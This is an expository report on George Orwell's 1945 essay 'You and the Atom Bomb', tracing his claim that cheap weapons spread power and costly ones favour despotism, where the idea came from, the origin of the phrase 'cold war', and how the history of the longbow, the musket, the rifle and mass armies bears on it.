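# Orwell's "You and the Atom Bomb" and the theory that cheap weapons spread power

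## What does Orwell argue in "You and the Atom Bomb"?

*You and the Atom Bomb* is a short essay on weapons and political power by the English novelist and journalist George Orwell. It appeared in Tribune, a left-wing London weekly, on 19 October 1945, ten weeks after the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Orwell proposes as a general rule that ages whose dominant weapon is costly or hard to make tend towards despotism, while ages whose dominant weapon is cheap and simple give ordinary people a chance. This report calls that claim Orwell's rule. He then applies it to the bomb and predicts that two or three unconquerable states will divide the world between them. The essay is also an early source for the phrase "cold war", and it has lately come up again in debates over whether artificial intelligence will concentrate power or spread it.

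Reprints and reference works often call the piece "You and the Atomic Bomb". The Los Angeles Times used that title in *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* in 2013, and a University of North Carolina bibliography also uses it.

### The occasion

Orwell begins by complaining that newspapers had printed diagrams of protons and neutrons and repeated the "useless statement" that the bomb should come under international control, but hardly anyone had asked in print how difficult it was to make. The Spectator's *Atoms and Politics* (1945), published the same day as his essay, shows the kind of talk he had in mind. This leading article on a House of Lords debate that week urged the United States to tell Russia, China, France and Britain whatever there was to tell, and wanted the Security Council of the new United Nations to control the bomb. Orwell had already shown little sympathy for sharing the secret.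 In a letter for the American magazine Partisan Review, written the day after news of Japan's surrender reached London, Orwell (1945) remarked that handing it to Russia "does seem to be carrying trustfulness a bit far".

To judge how difficult the bomb is to make, Orwell relies on President Harry Truman's decision to keep certain secrets from the Soviet Union and on remarks by Truman, which Orwell does not date. Truman probably made them on 8 October 1945, when he met reporters in Tennessee. According to the transcript at the Truman Library (1945), Truman said that scientists everywhere already knew the physics, and that the American secret was the engineering know-how. He doubted that sharing it would help other countries, because they lacked the industrial plant. He put the cost of the bomb at more than $2 billion. When a reporter asked whether Britain and Canada, the American partners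 in the project, could have built it by themselves, he said they could not. Reporters were not allowed to quote the president directly, which may partly explain why Orwell says the public had its information "in a rather indirect way".

### The argument in order

Orwell concludes from Truman's remarks that only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort needed to make the bomb. Some months earlier, when the bomb was still a rumour, many people had supposed that almost anybody could make one once physicists had split the atom. Orwell calls the industrial requirement "of cardinal importance", since it may mean that the bomb will intensify the political trends of the previous dozen years rather than reverse them.

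Orwell expects despotism when the dominant weapon of an age is "expensive or difficult to make", but he thinks that when it is "cheap and simple, the common people have a chance". He never defines "dominant", but his examples suggest he means the weapon that decides wars and revolts. He calls tanks, battleships and bombing planes "inherently tyrannical", and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades "inherently democratic". His reason is that a complex weapon adds to the strength of those who are already strong, while a simple one "gives claws to the weak".

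Orwell describes three stages in the history of weapons. In the first, the main weapon was the flintlock musket, used before the percussion cap (a small factory-made charge) replaced the flint. The musket was fairly effective and simple enough to make almost anywhere, and Orwell credits these qualities with the success of the American and French revolutions. Next came the breech-loading rifle, which a soldier loads at the rear of the barrel. It was more complicated, but scores of countries could still make it, and it was cheap, easy to smuggle and used little ammunition. Boers, Bulgars, Abyssinians, Moroccans and even Tibetans could therefore fight for their independence, "sometimes with success". In the third stage, Orwell argues, every advance in military technique has helped the state against the individual and the industrial country against the backward one. He counts five states able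 to wage large-scale war in 1939, three in 1945, and perhaps only two eventually.

Orwell's test for a democratic weapon changes slightly during the essay. The musket passed because almost anyone could make one, and the rifle because almost anyone could get one from a factory in another country. Tibetans could own rifles without a steel industry as long as they had a seller or a smuggler. So a weapon that is fairly hard to manufacture can still count as cheap under Orwell's rule, provided that many producers exist and no one can control the trade.

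Orwell expects the Russians to have the bomb within a few years, but he thinks people have been too quick to infer bigger and bloodier wars. He considers it most likely that the surviving great powers will tacitly agree never to use the bomb on one another and keep it, or the threat of it, for people who cannot hit back. Following the American writer James Burnham, he sees three empires taking shape, each under a self-appointed oligarchy, though the East Asian one is still only potential. He supports the forecast with the examples of the aeroplane and radio. People expected the aeroplane to abolish frontiers, but it made them impassable, and they expected radio to bring nations together, but it came to insulate them from one another. Orwell fears an epoch "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity", whereas H. G. Wells and others warned that mankind would destroy itself with its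 own weapons. He thinks the bomb might end large wars but indefinitely prolong a "peace that is no peace".

Set out as premises and conclusions, the argument runs as follows:

1. Ages tend towards despotism when their dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and give the common people a chance when it is cheap and simple.
2. The atomic bomb is the dominant weapon of the new age.
3. Only three or four countries can make it.
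4. Military technique since the breech-loading rifle has already been moving power towards the state and towards industrial countries.
5. Therefore the bomb will probably push that movement further, leaving fewer centres of power and less hope of successful revolt.
6. States that have the bomb cannot conquer one another and will probably agree, without saying so, not to use it on one another.
7. Therefore the likely outcome is two or three lasting super-states, despotic at home and never quite at peace abroad.

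Orwell assumes the second premise without stating it, and he does not explain how the bomb would put down a revolt. The premise deserves more scrutiny, because a government would find it hard to use a bomb that destroys a city against rebels in its own capital. The sixth premise is a claim about deterrence, and it could be true even if the price of weapons had no effect on liberty. The forecast of a nuclear stand-off could therefore come true without showing that the rule is right.

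### Two balances of power

Orwell words his rule in terms of power within states, the balance between despotism and the common people, but he applies it just as freely to power between states. He first pairs the two when he says that an easily made bomb would have wiped out the distinction between great and small states and greatly weakened "the power of the State over the individual". He pairs them again in his history of weapons and when he writes of "subject peoples and oppressed classes".

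The balance of power among states and the balance between a state and its people can move in different directions, as some of Orwell's examples show. He writes that the bomb may rob exploited classes and peoples of the power to revolt while putting the few states that own it "on a basis of military equality". The Abyssinians who used rifles to defend their independence were defending an empire ruled by an emperor, so the rifle helped a weak country resist strong ones without making its people any freer of their own ruler. If every government in the world could afford a weapon that no private group could, small states would gain power relative to large ones, while citizens would lose power relative to their governments.

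In 1947, in Partisan Review's series on the *Future of Socialism*, Orwell listed several ways the atomic age might go and called mutual restraint "the worst possibility of all". He thought it would produce two or three superstates that could not conquer one another or be overthrown from inside, and that might stay unchanged for thousands of years. He added that most of these dangers had been foreseeable long before anyone invented the bomb. This fits the 1945 essay, which describes the bomb as speeding up a process that tanks and bombers had begun.

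### The qualifications

Orwell hedges the rule more than its reputation suggests. He introduces it by saying "I have no doubt exceptions can be brought forward" and claims only that it holds generally. The Los Angeles Times left that clause out and began its quotation at "ages", with a capital letter, so the rule reads like a law. Orwell also says only that ages of expensive weapons "tend to be" despotic, and that a cheap weapon gives the common people "a chance", which is much less than democracy.

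These hedges make the rule more believable but harder to test. Because Orwell describes only a tendency, one despotism armed with muskets does not refute it, and he does not say how many such exceptions would.

Orwell's more important condition is that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". Rifles had not become expensive by 1945, yet he says that a popular insurrection had been a more serious business in the eighteenth century, when people had muskets, than in his own day. Cheapness alone therefore can't make a weapon democratic. The difference must lie in what governments had acquired in the meantime, such as tanks, which a crowd armed only with rifles can't stop. On this reading no weapon is "inherently" democratic, although the essay says otherwise two lines earlier, because the effect of a cheap weapon depends on what other weapons exist at the time.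 Anyone who applies the rule to a new technology has to ask both what it costs and whether somebody richer can buy the counter to it.

Orwell says the trend could reverse if someone discovered a weapon, or more broadly "a method of fighting", that does not depend on great concentrations of industrial plant. The broader phrase includes tactics and organisation as well as hardware.

### A bomb as cheap as a bicycle

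At the end of the essay, Orwell returns to the rumour he began with and asks what would have happened if the bomb had been as easy to manufacture as "a bicycle or an alarm clock". He says it "might well have plunged us back into barbarism", or it might have ended national sovereignty and the centralised police state. He does not choose between the two.

By Orwell's rule, a cheap, simple and dominant bomb with no obvious answer to it should have given the common people their chance. The rule deals only with despotism and its opposite, so it doesn't explain why he also thought such a bomb might lead to barbarism. His worry probably comes from an image at the start of the essay, in which "some lonely lunatic in a laboratory" blows up civilisation as easily as lighting a firework. A musket gives one person very little power. To overthrow a government with muskets, thousands of people have to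 want the same thing and act together, and that need for numbers is part of what makes the weapon democratic. An atomic bomb as cheap as a bicycle could be used by one person alone. Orwell does not spell out this distinction, but his hesitation makes sense only if something like it is true. Those who cite him as an advocate of putting powerful weapons in everyone's hands have to ignore his concern about barbarism.

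### The phrase "cold war"

Orwell uses the phrase once, when he asks what beliefs and what social structure would prevail in a state that was unconquerable and in permanent "cold war" with its neighbours. The phrase was older, though the Los Angeles Times and many others credit him with coining it. Fred Shapiro (2002), in *Major Antedating of "Cold War"*, reported the heading "Hitler's Cold War" in the American weekly The Nation for 26 March 1938. *Cold War*, a history of the term from the AlliiertenMuseum (Allied Museum) in Berlin, goes back to 1893, when the German socialist Eduard Bernstein used the expression for the European arms race: "There is no shooting, but there is bleeding." Anders Stephanson, in *Fourteen Notes on the Very Concept of the Cold War*, explains that the fourteenth-century Castilian writer Don Juan Manuel, mistakenly credited with the phrase, wrote of a "tepid" war,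 which an editor in 1860 printed as "cold".

Orwell's claim to have used "cold war" first is therefore narrow. Oxford University Press' *George Orwell and the origin of the term 'cold war'* (2015) suggests that he was the first to apply the term to conditions after the Second World War. But the Wordorigins entry *cold war* (2020) quotes the American journalist Dorothy Thompson, in January 1945, on continuing a "cold war against Germany" once the fighting was over. The same entry credits Orwell with the first public use of the term for the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, which is the safer claim. His other famous phrase, "peace that is no peace", also had a forerunner. Orwell put it in quotation marks, as if repeating something, and the AlliiertenMuseum found the British economist Graham Hutton writing in 1939 of "an armed peace (which is no peace)".

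Orwell's cold war is best read, as it usually is, as a stand-off between rival super-states. His three empires were dividing up the whole earth, so their neighbours would mainly have been each other, and in the *Future of Socialism* series he wrote of "a continuous phony war against rival states". American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Origins*, an encyclopedia article, instead describes the cold war as a relation between the powerful and the weak, in which the super-states use the bomb to intimidate smaller neighbours. Orwell's passage about people unable to retaliate gives this reading some support.

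Orwell used the phrase again in the Observer in March 1946, about Soviet policy towards Britain, but American Heritage (1997) records that neither use attracted much attention. The financier Bernard Baruch publicized it in a speech in April 1947, and the columnist Walter Lippmann made it widely known that autumn with a series of articles and a book. Tribune's readers had responded to a different part of the essay, debating weapons technology and what it meant for bigger and smaller powers, according to Stephanson.

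## Where did the idea come from?

Orwell names two writers in "You and the Atom Bomb", James Burnham and H. G. Wells, but credits nobody with the rule about cheap and expensive weapons. He calls the thought behind it a commonplace, so we can only infer the rule's origin from similar older books and from what Orwell had done and written before 1945.

### Burnham's three empires

Burnham, an American philosopher and former Trotskyist, wrote *The Managerial Revolution* in 1940 and published it in 1941. Orwell summarised its theory in his May 1946 essay *Second Thoughts on James Burnham*. According to this summary, Burnham held that capitalism was disappearing but socialism was not replacing it. Control of production was passing to "managers", a group that included business executives, technicians, bureaucrats and soldiers. They would abolish private property but keep power and privilege for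 themselves. Their societies would form super-states around the main industrial centres of Europe, Asia and America. These states would fight over the rest of the earth, though none was likely to defeat the others outright.

In 1945 Orwell kept Burnham's three empires, the stalemate between them and the rule by oligarchy, but changed which countries would lead the empires. Burnham had taken a German victory almost for granted. He expected Russia to split between its neighbours, and he named Japan, Germany and the United States as the cores of the future empires. Orwell replaced Germany with Russia and Japan with China, and judged that the miscalculation "does not affect the main argument". That was generous, since Burnham had been wrong about two of the three cores. Seven months later Orwell wrote more harshly that Burnham's predictions had turned out false wherever they could be checked.

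As Orwell reports Burnham's theory, super-states arise because planning replaces the market and managers replace owners, regardless of the price of weapons. Orwell added a military reason to Burnham's economic one, which is that only a huge industrial power can make the decisive weapon. The two reasons are independent, so even if three super-states had appeared on schedule, they would have been poor evidence for Orwell's rule.

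### Wells and the bomb in a handbag

Orwell says that Wells and others had been warning for forty or fifty years that mankind might destroy itself, but he does not name a book. The most likely candidate is *The World Set Free* (1914), a novel in which Wells described "atomic bombs" three decades before anyone built one. Airmen drop them by hand from aeroplanes, and the bombs keep erupting long after they land, until most of the world's capitals are burning. The narrator says that even before the war a man could carry enough energy in a handbag to wreck half a city, and that any small band of malcontents could use it.

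Orwell's "lonely lunatic in a laboratory" resembles Wells's man with the handbag, but the image need not have come from Wells. Orwell attributes it to a rumour that had gone round some months earlier, and by then mad scientists were stock figures in popular fiction.

Orwell's two guesses about what might follow from a bomb as cheap as a bicycle, barbarism or the end of national sovereignty, match Wells's novel better. Both happen in the novel, one after the other. Civilisation breaks down, and then the surviving rulers meet at Brissago, on Lake Maggiore, and give up their sovereignty to a world government. Wells imagined a bomb that small groups could carry and hide. Orwell thought the real one was beyond the reach of such groups, and expected neither the breakdown nor the world government.

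### The commonplace about gunpowder

Orwell says people had pointed out the connection between gunpowder and the fall of feudalism "over and over again", but he cites none of them. Older texts can show how long the idea had circulated, but not where he came across it.

Aristotle's *Politics* links a city's form of government to the cost of its soldiers' equipment. Where the land suits horses, he says, a strong oligarchy is likely, because the city depends on cavalry for its safety and only the rich can keep horses. Heavy infantry also favours the well-off, who can pay for armour, while light-armed troops and navies draw on the poor and favour democracy. He says that horsemen ruled the earliest Greek cities after the kings, and that more people gained a share in government as infantry became more important. Because light troops often beat the rich in civil conflicts, he advises oligarchs to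 have their sons trained in light-armed fighting.

This is Orwell's rule as it applies to power within states, with one large difference. Aristotle's citizens bought their own equipment, so only those who could afford weapons could fight. A modern government buys weapons for its soldiers, so it can arm many poor men without giving them any say in how it rules.

Adam Smith applied the same kind of reasoning to power between states. In Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he wrote that a musket cost more than a javelin or a bow, that a cannon cost more than a catapult, and that the powder fired at a peacetime review could not be recovered. This expense gave an advantage to "an opulent and civilized over a poor and barbarous nation". In ancient times rich peoples had found it hard to defend themselves against poor ones, and firearms had reversed this. Smith welcomed the change because he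 thought that gunpowder, though it seemed harmful at first, had helped civilisation to last and to spread.

Orwell starts from the same fact about cost as Smith but regrets its effect, complaining that military technique has favoured the industrialised country over the backward one. He sees that advantage from the side of the Moroccans and the Abyssinians. The two men also class the musket differently, because Smith compares it with a bow and finds it expensive, while Orwell compares it with a tank and finds it cheap. Whether a weapon counts as expensive under the rule therefore depends on what it is compared with. Smith published his view in 1776, the year American colonists armed with what Orwell would call democratic weapons declared their independence. Smith also did not think that costly arms and professional armies must lead to despotism at home. He argued that an army commanded by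 a country's leading men cannot endanger liberty and may even protect it, because a ruler who feels secure can tolerate criticism.

Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, comes closest to Orwell's wording. In *Anti-Dühring* (1878), he answered the German philosopher Eugen Dühring, who held that economic arrangements follow from political force. Engels replied that force needs weapons, which somebody has to produce. Firearms required industry and money, which the townspeople had, so guns became the weapons of the towns and of the kings allied with them. Cannon broke the castle walls, bullets pierced the knights' armour, and the nobles lost their supremacy when their cavalry was defeated.

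On Engels's account, the commonplace that gunpowder ended feudalism gives Orwell less support than he suggests. Guns defeated the knights because the guns were products of urban wealth, and the winners were merchants and monarchs. That is a reason to think that weapons shape politics, but not that cheap weapons help the common people. For that claim, Orwell has to rely on the later history of the musket.

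In 1895 Engels came closer to the other half of Orwell's argument, that complex weapons make the strong stronger. His introduction to a new edition of Marx's *The Class Struggles in France* explained why fighting at the barricades had become largely obsolete. Armies were larger, railways moved them faster, and their rifles were far better. In 1848 insurgents could still make ammunition out of powder and lead, but the new cartridges were complicated factory products that differed from one rifle to the next, so rebels often could not use the rifles they got hold of. Orwell says that "a few observers" had noticed the trend before 1914. Engels fits that description, though this does not prove that Orwell had read him. Orwell still places the breech-loading rifle in the age of democracy, because small nations could smuggle it in, whereas Engels, who was thinking of workers in European cities,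 believed it had already helped to tip the balance towards the army.

### Rifles in Spain and in London

In the first half of 1937 Orwell fought in the Spanish Civil War with the militia of the POUM, a small anti-Stalinist Marxist party, until a sniper shot him through the throat. In *Homage to Catalonia* (1938) he describes a force in which officers and men drew the same pay, nobody saluted, and he was handed a rusty German rifle dated 1896. He also describes how, once the Republic depended on the Soviet Union for arms, the Communists gained influence and kept weapons from their rivals on the left. In "Looking Back on the Spanish War", written in 1942, he concluded that Franco's side won because "they had modern arms and the others hadn't". His experience in Spain contained both parts of his later rule, since men with old rifles had run something like a democratic army and had lost to an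 enemy supplied by two industrial states.

In June 1940, with a German invasion expected within weeks, Orwell joined what became the Home Guard, Britain's part-time volunteer defence force. That month he wrote to the magazine Time and Tide, calling on the government to arm the people. The letter appears in *Orwell Aims Rifle at Colonel Blimp*, a collection of his writings on the fan site Orwell Today. He asked for shotguns and hand grenades, and accepted that some weapons might reach the wrong hands. At first his platoon had about one rifle for every six men, all stored in one place where a single bomb could destroy them. By the following April, as he told American readers in his *London Letter* (1941), the men kept their rifles at home, though only after a struggle.

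Orwell made his best-known remark about guns in an Evening Standard article of 8 January 1941, which Orwell Today transcribes in part. He wrote that totalitarian states can do great things, but they cannot give a factory worker a rifle and tell him to keep it in his bedroom. He called the rifle on the worker's wall "the symbol of democracy" and said it is "our job to see that it stays there".

In 1941 Orwell held that the Home Guard could exist only in a country where people felt free, which implies that a government dares to hand out rifles because its people are free. In 1945 he reversed the cause and treated the rifle as a reason for freedom. Both may be partly true, so finding armed citizens and democracy in the same country does not show which produced the other.

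Orwell also saw in the Home Guard how little a rifle changed by itself. Retired colonels and wealthy businessmen held nearly all the commands, because a working man had neither the spare time for the paperwork nor the £50 a year that an officer could expect to spend on his unit. Orwell still had hopes for the force. Late in 1941 he wrote that close to a million working men had rifles in their bedrooms and did not want to give them up, and that the possibilities "hardly need pointing out". He predicted that the Home Guard would outlast the danger of invasion and probably the war. The government stood it down in December 1944, before the war ended, and took the rifles back.

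In the 1945 essay, Orwell wrote that "a method of fighting" might reverse the trend towards concentrated power, a phrase that may owe something to these years. He admired the training school at Osterley Park, where Tom Wintringham and other veterans of Spain taught guerrilla warfare and street fighting, and he wanted the Home Guard to follow their example. Before writing the essay, he had served in two forces that hoped tactics would make up for their lack of equipment.

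### Super-states before the bomb

Orwell's remarks about the aeroplane and radio come from his own journalism. In his Tribune column, "As I Please", on 12 May 1944, he mocked writers who kept repeating that modern inventions had abolished distance and frontiers. He thought the inventions had increased nationalism and made travel much harder. In a passage that AZ Quotes reproduces, he recalled that before 1914 a traveller needed a passport only for Russia. He was complaining about how governments used the machines, not about what the machines cost.

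Six days later, in a private letter, Orwell described his fear of a world of two or three great super-states that could not conquer one another, and in which two and two could make five if the leader wished it. Open Culture's *George Orwell Explains in a Revealing 1944 Letter Why He'd Write 1984* (2014) presents the letter as an early statement of the fears behind the novel. Orwell later told his publisher that he had thought of the book in 1944 as a result of the Tehran Conference, where Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin had met the previous winter. He therefore had the idea of the super-states more than a year before Hiroshima, and the bomb gave him a new reason to think they would last.

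### What happened to the argument after 1945

By May 1946, Orwell had come to believe that a huge and everlasting slave empire would not come about, or "if established, will not endure", because slavery was no longer a stable basis for society. He also expected Soviet policy, if it continued, to lead to a war fought with atomic bombs, although his earlier forecast had assumed that the great powers would agree not to use them on one another.

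Orwell's main charge against Burnham was that at each point he predicted "a continuation of the thing that is happening". Orwell called this a mental disease, rooted partly in the worship of power. "You and the Atom Bomb" is open to the same charge, since it had also projected existing trends forward. Orwell still believed in the general drift. The 1946 essay mentions the weakness of workers against the centralised state and the growing helplessness of small countries against big ones, along with the concentration of industry and finance and the rise of one-party police rule, but it leaves out the price of weapons. Orwell now wanted to know why people desire power so strongly when machines have made it unnecessary for anyone to live as a drudge.

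By 1947 Orwell was gloomy again. "Toward European Unity", his contribution to the *Future of Socialism* series, brings back the unconquerable super-states, but now fear of the bomb, rather than its price, keeps them in place. In 1945 he had thought that only a new weapon or way of fighting could reverse the trend, but now the one way out he could imagine was to make democratic socialism work over a large area, which in practice meant western Europe.

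Orwell described the super-states most fully in *1984*, in a forbidden book that the hero reads. Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia fight an endless, limited war around the edges of their territory. They dropped some hundreds of atomic bombs in the 1950s, until every ruling group saw that a few more would end organised society and their own power with it. Since then, without any formal agreement, they have only stored them. This is the same tacit restraint as in the 1945 essay, except that it follows a nuclear war. But the three powers are now unconquerable because of Eurasia's land, Oceania's oceans and the numbers and industriousness of Eastasia's people, rather than because of the bomb.

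Expensive weapons still matter in *1984*, but for a different reason. Building a Floating Fortress, the successor to the battleship, uses up labour that could have built several hundred cargo ships, and the waste is deliberate. If everyone had enough to eat and time to think, people would see that the ruling minority served no function and would get rid of it, so the rulers use up the surplus in war. In the 1945 essay, a costly weapon protects a government because its subjects cannot make one, whereas in the novel it protects the government because making it keeps the subjects poor, even if it is never used. The economist Murray Rothbard, in an essay carried by Mises Daily, called perpetual cold war the key to the novel's totalitarian regimes. The forbidden book in the novel supports that reading, since Orwell writes in a later passage that the super-states would gain nothing by conquering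 one another.

Rifles and hand grenades, both on Orwell's 1945 list of democratic weapons, are still used in the world of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, but they don't make anyone freer. An older idea survives in one remark, that a country without modern industry is helpless in war. Inside Oceania, however, the decisive machine is the telescreen, a television that watches its viewers. A member of the ruling party later claims to have helped write the forbidden book, so its theory is not simply Orwell's own. But the forbidden book never suggests that Oceania's people stay obedient because they cannot afford the right weapon.

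## Does the history of weapons bear the rule out?

Historians have written much about whether weapons shape politics, but very little about Orwell's essay. The military historian Clifford Rogers comes closer to Orwell's rule than most in *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War* (1993), but he mentions Orwell only for the idea in *1984* that words shape ideas. Testing the rule therefore requires evidence that scholars gathered for other purposes.

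### The longbow

For about two and a half centuries before 1300, armoured horsemen decided most European battles. By Rogers's figures, a knight's horses, arms and armour cost about £32 in the mid-thirteenth century, more than ten years' wages for a foot archer. Early in the fifteenth century, a bowman could equip himself well for £1 6s 8d. Between 1302 and 1346, Flemish and Swiss infantry with pole weapons, and English archers fighting beside dismounted knights, learned to beat cavalry. At Courtrai in 1302, the county of Flanders mustered a larger army than the kingdom of France.

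Rogers argues that this "Infantry Revolution" gave commoners more political weight. The Flemish guilds, which had organised the troops at Courtrai, gained political power and control of their own finances after the battle. In England, the first record of the Commons meeting apart from the Lords dates from 1341, shortly after a run of victories by English bowmen. The Commons were soon demanding concessions in return for taxes. The rebels of 1381, most of whom carried longbows, got rid of the poll tax.

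All this fits Orwell's rule well, but Rogers says that the connection was not simple, and that kings needed the commoners' money as much as their military service. One of his supporting details is also weaker than it looks. He notes that an Englishman needed an income of 40 shillings a year from land to vote, the same income that obliged him to own a bow. But Parliament introduced this voting requirement in 1430 to exclude poorer men, when English archers had been winning battles for a century.

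In *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption* (2015), the economists Douglas Allen and Peter Leeson argue that rulers may reject a cheap weapon because it would spread power. They ask why only England made the longbow a mainstay of its army. At Halidon Hill in 1333, 8,000 English troops destroyed a Scottish force of about 15,000 and lost 14 men, yet Scotland and France kept to the crossbow, which Allen and Leeson consider the inferior weapon. In their account, the longbow was cheap and easy to make, and a ruler who adopted it had to train large numbers of his subjects to use it. A rebellious noble could then lead those subjects against him. English kings were secure enough to take the risk, but French and Scottish kings were not. Rogers quotes a remark that supports this explanation: Charles VI of France gave up universal archery training when he realised that the common archers, if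 they gathered together, "would have been more powerful than the princes and nobles".

Allen and Leeson agree with Orwell that a cheap weapon threatens rulers. But if rulers can see the threat, they can refuse the weapon, and its price no longer determines the politics of the age. Cheap weapons will then appear mainly in countries whose governments were already secure, even if the weapons did nothing to improve those governments.

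Their explanation has difficulties too. England was only relatively stable, since its political elite deposed Edward II in 1327 and Richard II in 1399. Rogers says the French tried many times to raise a comparable body of archers and failed, which suggests they lacked skill as well as nerve. An average war bow took around 100 pounds of force to draw, and England had built up its supply of strong archers over decades of fighting in Wales and Scotland.

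In *Tragedy and Hope* (1966), the American historian Carroll Quigley distinguished amateur weapons, which ordinary people can afford and quickly learn to use, from specialist weapons, which are costly or take long training. He thought that amateur weapons favour democracy because a minority cannot easily force its will on a majority that is equally well armed. This is close to Orwell's rule, except that Quigley considered training as well as price. The longbow meets only one of his two conditions for an amateur weapon, because a poor man could buy one but needed years of practice to use it in battle.

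Orwell's claim about expensive weapons fits this period better. After about 1420, heavy guns could knock down castle walls that had once held out for months. By 1442 the French government was spending more than twice as much on artillery as on traditional arms such as bows and lances. Rogers argues that large states could afford big siege trains while their subjects and smaller neighbours generally could not, so kings subdued regions that had long defied them, collected more tax there and bought more guns. Yet the price of a single cannon, weight for weight, had fallen by about a third. The cost of the whole siege train favoured kings, so the price of one weapon can be a poor guide to who can afford to use it. The advantage faded after 1520, when engineers developed low earthwork fortresses that could withstand the guns.

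### The musket

The American Revolution is a good test of Orwell's claim that the musket could be made almost anywhere. The Americans made some muskets, but a musket is useless without powder. *The Gunpowder Shortage* (Dick, 2013) reports that the colonies had one powder mill in 1775, and that in August of that year George Washington's army outside Boston had only half a pound of powder per man.

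The bottleneck was saltpetre, the main ingredient of gunpowder, which took half a year or more to produce from soil soaked in urine. Southern planters also extracted it from the earth floors of their tobacco barns, but Military History Now's *How An Alarming Shortage of Gunpowder Nearly Ended America's Bid for Independence* (2012) reports that a barrel of this earth yielded enough saltpetre for less than a pound of powder.

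The historian Orlando Stephenson (1925), in *The Supply of Gunpowder in 1776*, calculated that the Americans had about 2.3 million pounds of powder available in the first two and a half years of the war. Some 1.45 million pounds came ready-made from abroad, and American mills made another 700,000 from imported saltpetre. Powder made from American saltpetre made up about 115,000 pounds, or 5 per cent of the total. Many of the guns were foreign as well. According to Smithsonian Magazine, France had smuggled in about 60,000 weapons by the end of 1777, roughly one for every soldier in the Continental Army. Dick cites estimates that the French supplied up to 90 per cent of the American arms in the Saratoga campaign that year, and practically all of the powder.

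Orwell's claim, then, fails as a statement about manufacture in the case he chose to illustrate it. In his defense, colonists had made powder in the seventeenth century and let their mills decay only because British powder was cheaper, so with a few years' notice they might have made enough of their own. The rule also holds if people need only be able to get the weapon, not make it. But the Americans got theirs because the French monarchy wanted to weaken Britain, and such help depends on a quarrel between great powers as much as on the price of a musket.

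The French Revolution is also a poor example of home-made arms. On 14 July 1789 the Paris crowd took about 30,000 of the king's muskets from a store at the Invalides, and then went to the Bastille for powder. The crowd could keep the muskets because many of the king's soldiers would no longer fight for him.

A broader objection is that European armies had adopted the flintlock by about 1700. For most of the next century it was the standard weapon of Louis XIV, Frederick the Great and Catherine the Great, whose drilled infantry strengthened absolute monarchy. Orwell said only that cheap weapons give ordinary people a chance, and they may not get that chance for a long time. But the flintlock can't explain the American and French revolutions by itself, because absolute monarchs had relied on it for three generations before them.

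### The breech-loading rifle

Orwell's five examples of peoples who fought for independence with rifles have a mixed record:

- The Boers beat the British in 1881 and lost to them in 1902.
- Ottoman forces crushed the Bulgarian rising of 1876, and it took a Russian invasion to free the country.
- The Moroccans of the Rif routed a Spanish army in 1921, but France and Spain together defeated them in 1926.
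- The Tibetans could not stop a British expedition in 1904, though they drove out Chinese troops a few years later and governed themselves until 1950.
- The Abyssinians destroyed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 and lost to Italian aircraft, tanks and poison gas forty years later.

Orwell's phrase "sometimes with success" fairly describes this record. The later defeats of the Moroccans and Abyssinians also fit his account, because the winners had weapons their opponents could not buy.

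Orwell left out how Europeans used the same rifles. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), the historian Daniel Headrick argued that new technology made colonial conquest cheap enough for European governments to attempt on a large scale. Steamboats carried troops up rivers, quinine kept them alive in malarial country, and breech-loaders and later machine guns let small forces defeat large ones. African smiths could repair an old musket, but few could make a breech-loader or the metal cartridges it fired. In the Brussels Act of 1890, the colonial powers agreed to restrict the sale of modern rifles across most of Africa. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with rifles, machine guns and artillery killed about 11,000 men and lost fewer than fifty.

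Europe took nearly all of Africa during what Orwell called the "great age of democracy and of national self-determination". Rifles were cheap for anyone who could buy them from a European factory, but European governments could try to block the sales. Abyssinia escaped conquest largely because Emperor Menelik II bought rifles from several competing powers, including Italy, before he fought the Italians. He also used his rifles to conquer peoples to the south who had hardly any.

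Rogers finds something similar in the earlier period. He argues that cheap infantry let European states send large numbers of surplus farm workers overseas as soldiers, and that the conquests of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries would have been impossible without it. So weapons that gave commoners more influence at home also helped their rulers dominate other peoples.

### When governments need many soldiers

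The sociologist Stanislav Andreski offered another explanation for the link between warfare and equality. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), he introduced the military participation ratio, the share of a population that takes part in war. He argued that societies become more equal as this ratio rises, because a government that needs most of its men to fight has to give them something in return.

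Andreski's explanation doesn't depend on cheap weapons. In Orwell's account, people have power because they could revolt, which requires weapons the government does not control. Andreski's conscripts have power because they could refuse to serve, or serve badly, even if the weapons are expensive. A conscript in a tank crew can't afford a tank, but the tank is no use without a crew. This gives him bargaining power only as long as the government needs him.

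Orwell's rule and Andreski's theory predict different outcomes for the first half of the twentieth century, when weapons grew more expensive and armies grew larger. Under Orwell's rule those decades should have favoured despotism, while under Andreski's theory they should have brought greater equality. Dictatorships did take over much of Europe. But several countries also introduced universal suffrage around the First World War, and the share of income going to the richest fell sharply in countries that fought the mass wars.

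In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) examined what made armies so large, using figures for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 that covered 443 cases of a country at war in a given year. They compared army sizes before and after both 1789, when the French Revolution began, and 1859, when France first made major use of railways in war. After 1859 armies were larger by about 2 million men on average, and the share of the population under arms rose by two percentage points, from an eighteenth-century average of 1.6 per cent. They found no comparable jump after 1789. Railways mattered because trains could keep millions of men supplied, whereas an army that lived off the land starved once it had eaten everything nearby. Each extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops.

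Onorato and colleagues admit that countries that wanted big armies might also have built more railways, though they give evidence against this, and leaving out both world wars makes a real difference to their estimates. The study still counts against Orwell's picture of the musket age as the time when the people entered politics with guns in their hands. Most of the growth in armies came later and depended on railways, a clear case of concentrated industrial plant. The cheap rifle played a smaller part, since the researchers say that breech-loaders made large armies more worth having.

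Mass armies did not have to be democratic, either. Japan adopted universal conscription in 1873 and tsarist Russia in 1874, decades before Britain in 1916 and the United States in 1917. Communist China adopted it in 1953. Onorato and colleagues point out that men who fight often gain the same rights as everyone else, but that those rights may be very limited. The Chinese Communists abolished landlords' privileges and recruited large numbers of peasants, but did not give them a free vote. Andreski's theory allows for this, because he treated the strictness of command as separate from the number of soldiers. A dictatorship can offer its conscripts land, status or national glory, punish those who refuse to serve, and take the rifles back afterwards.

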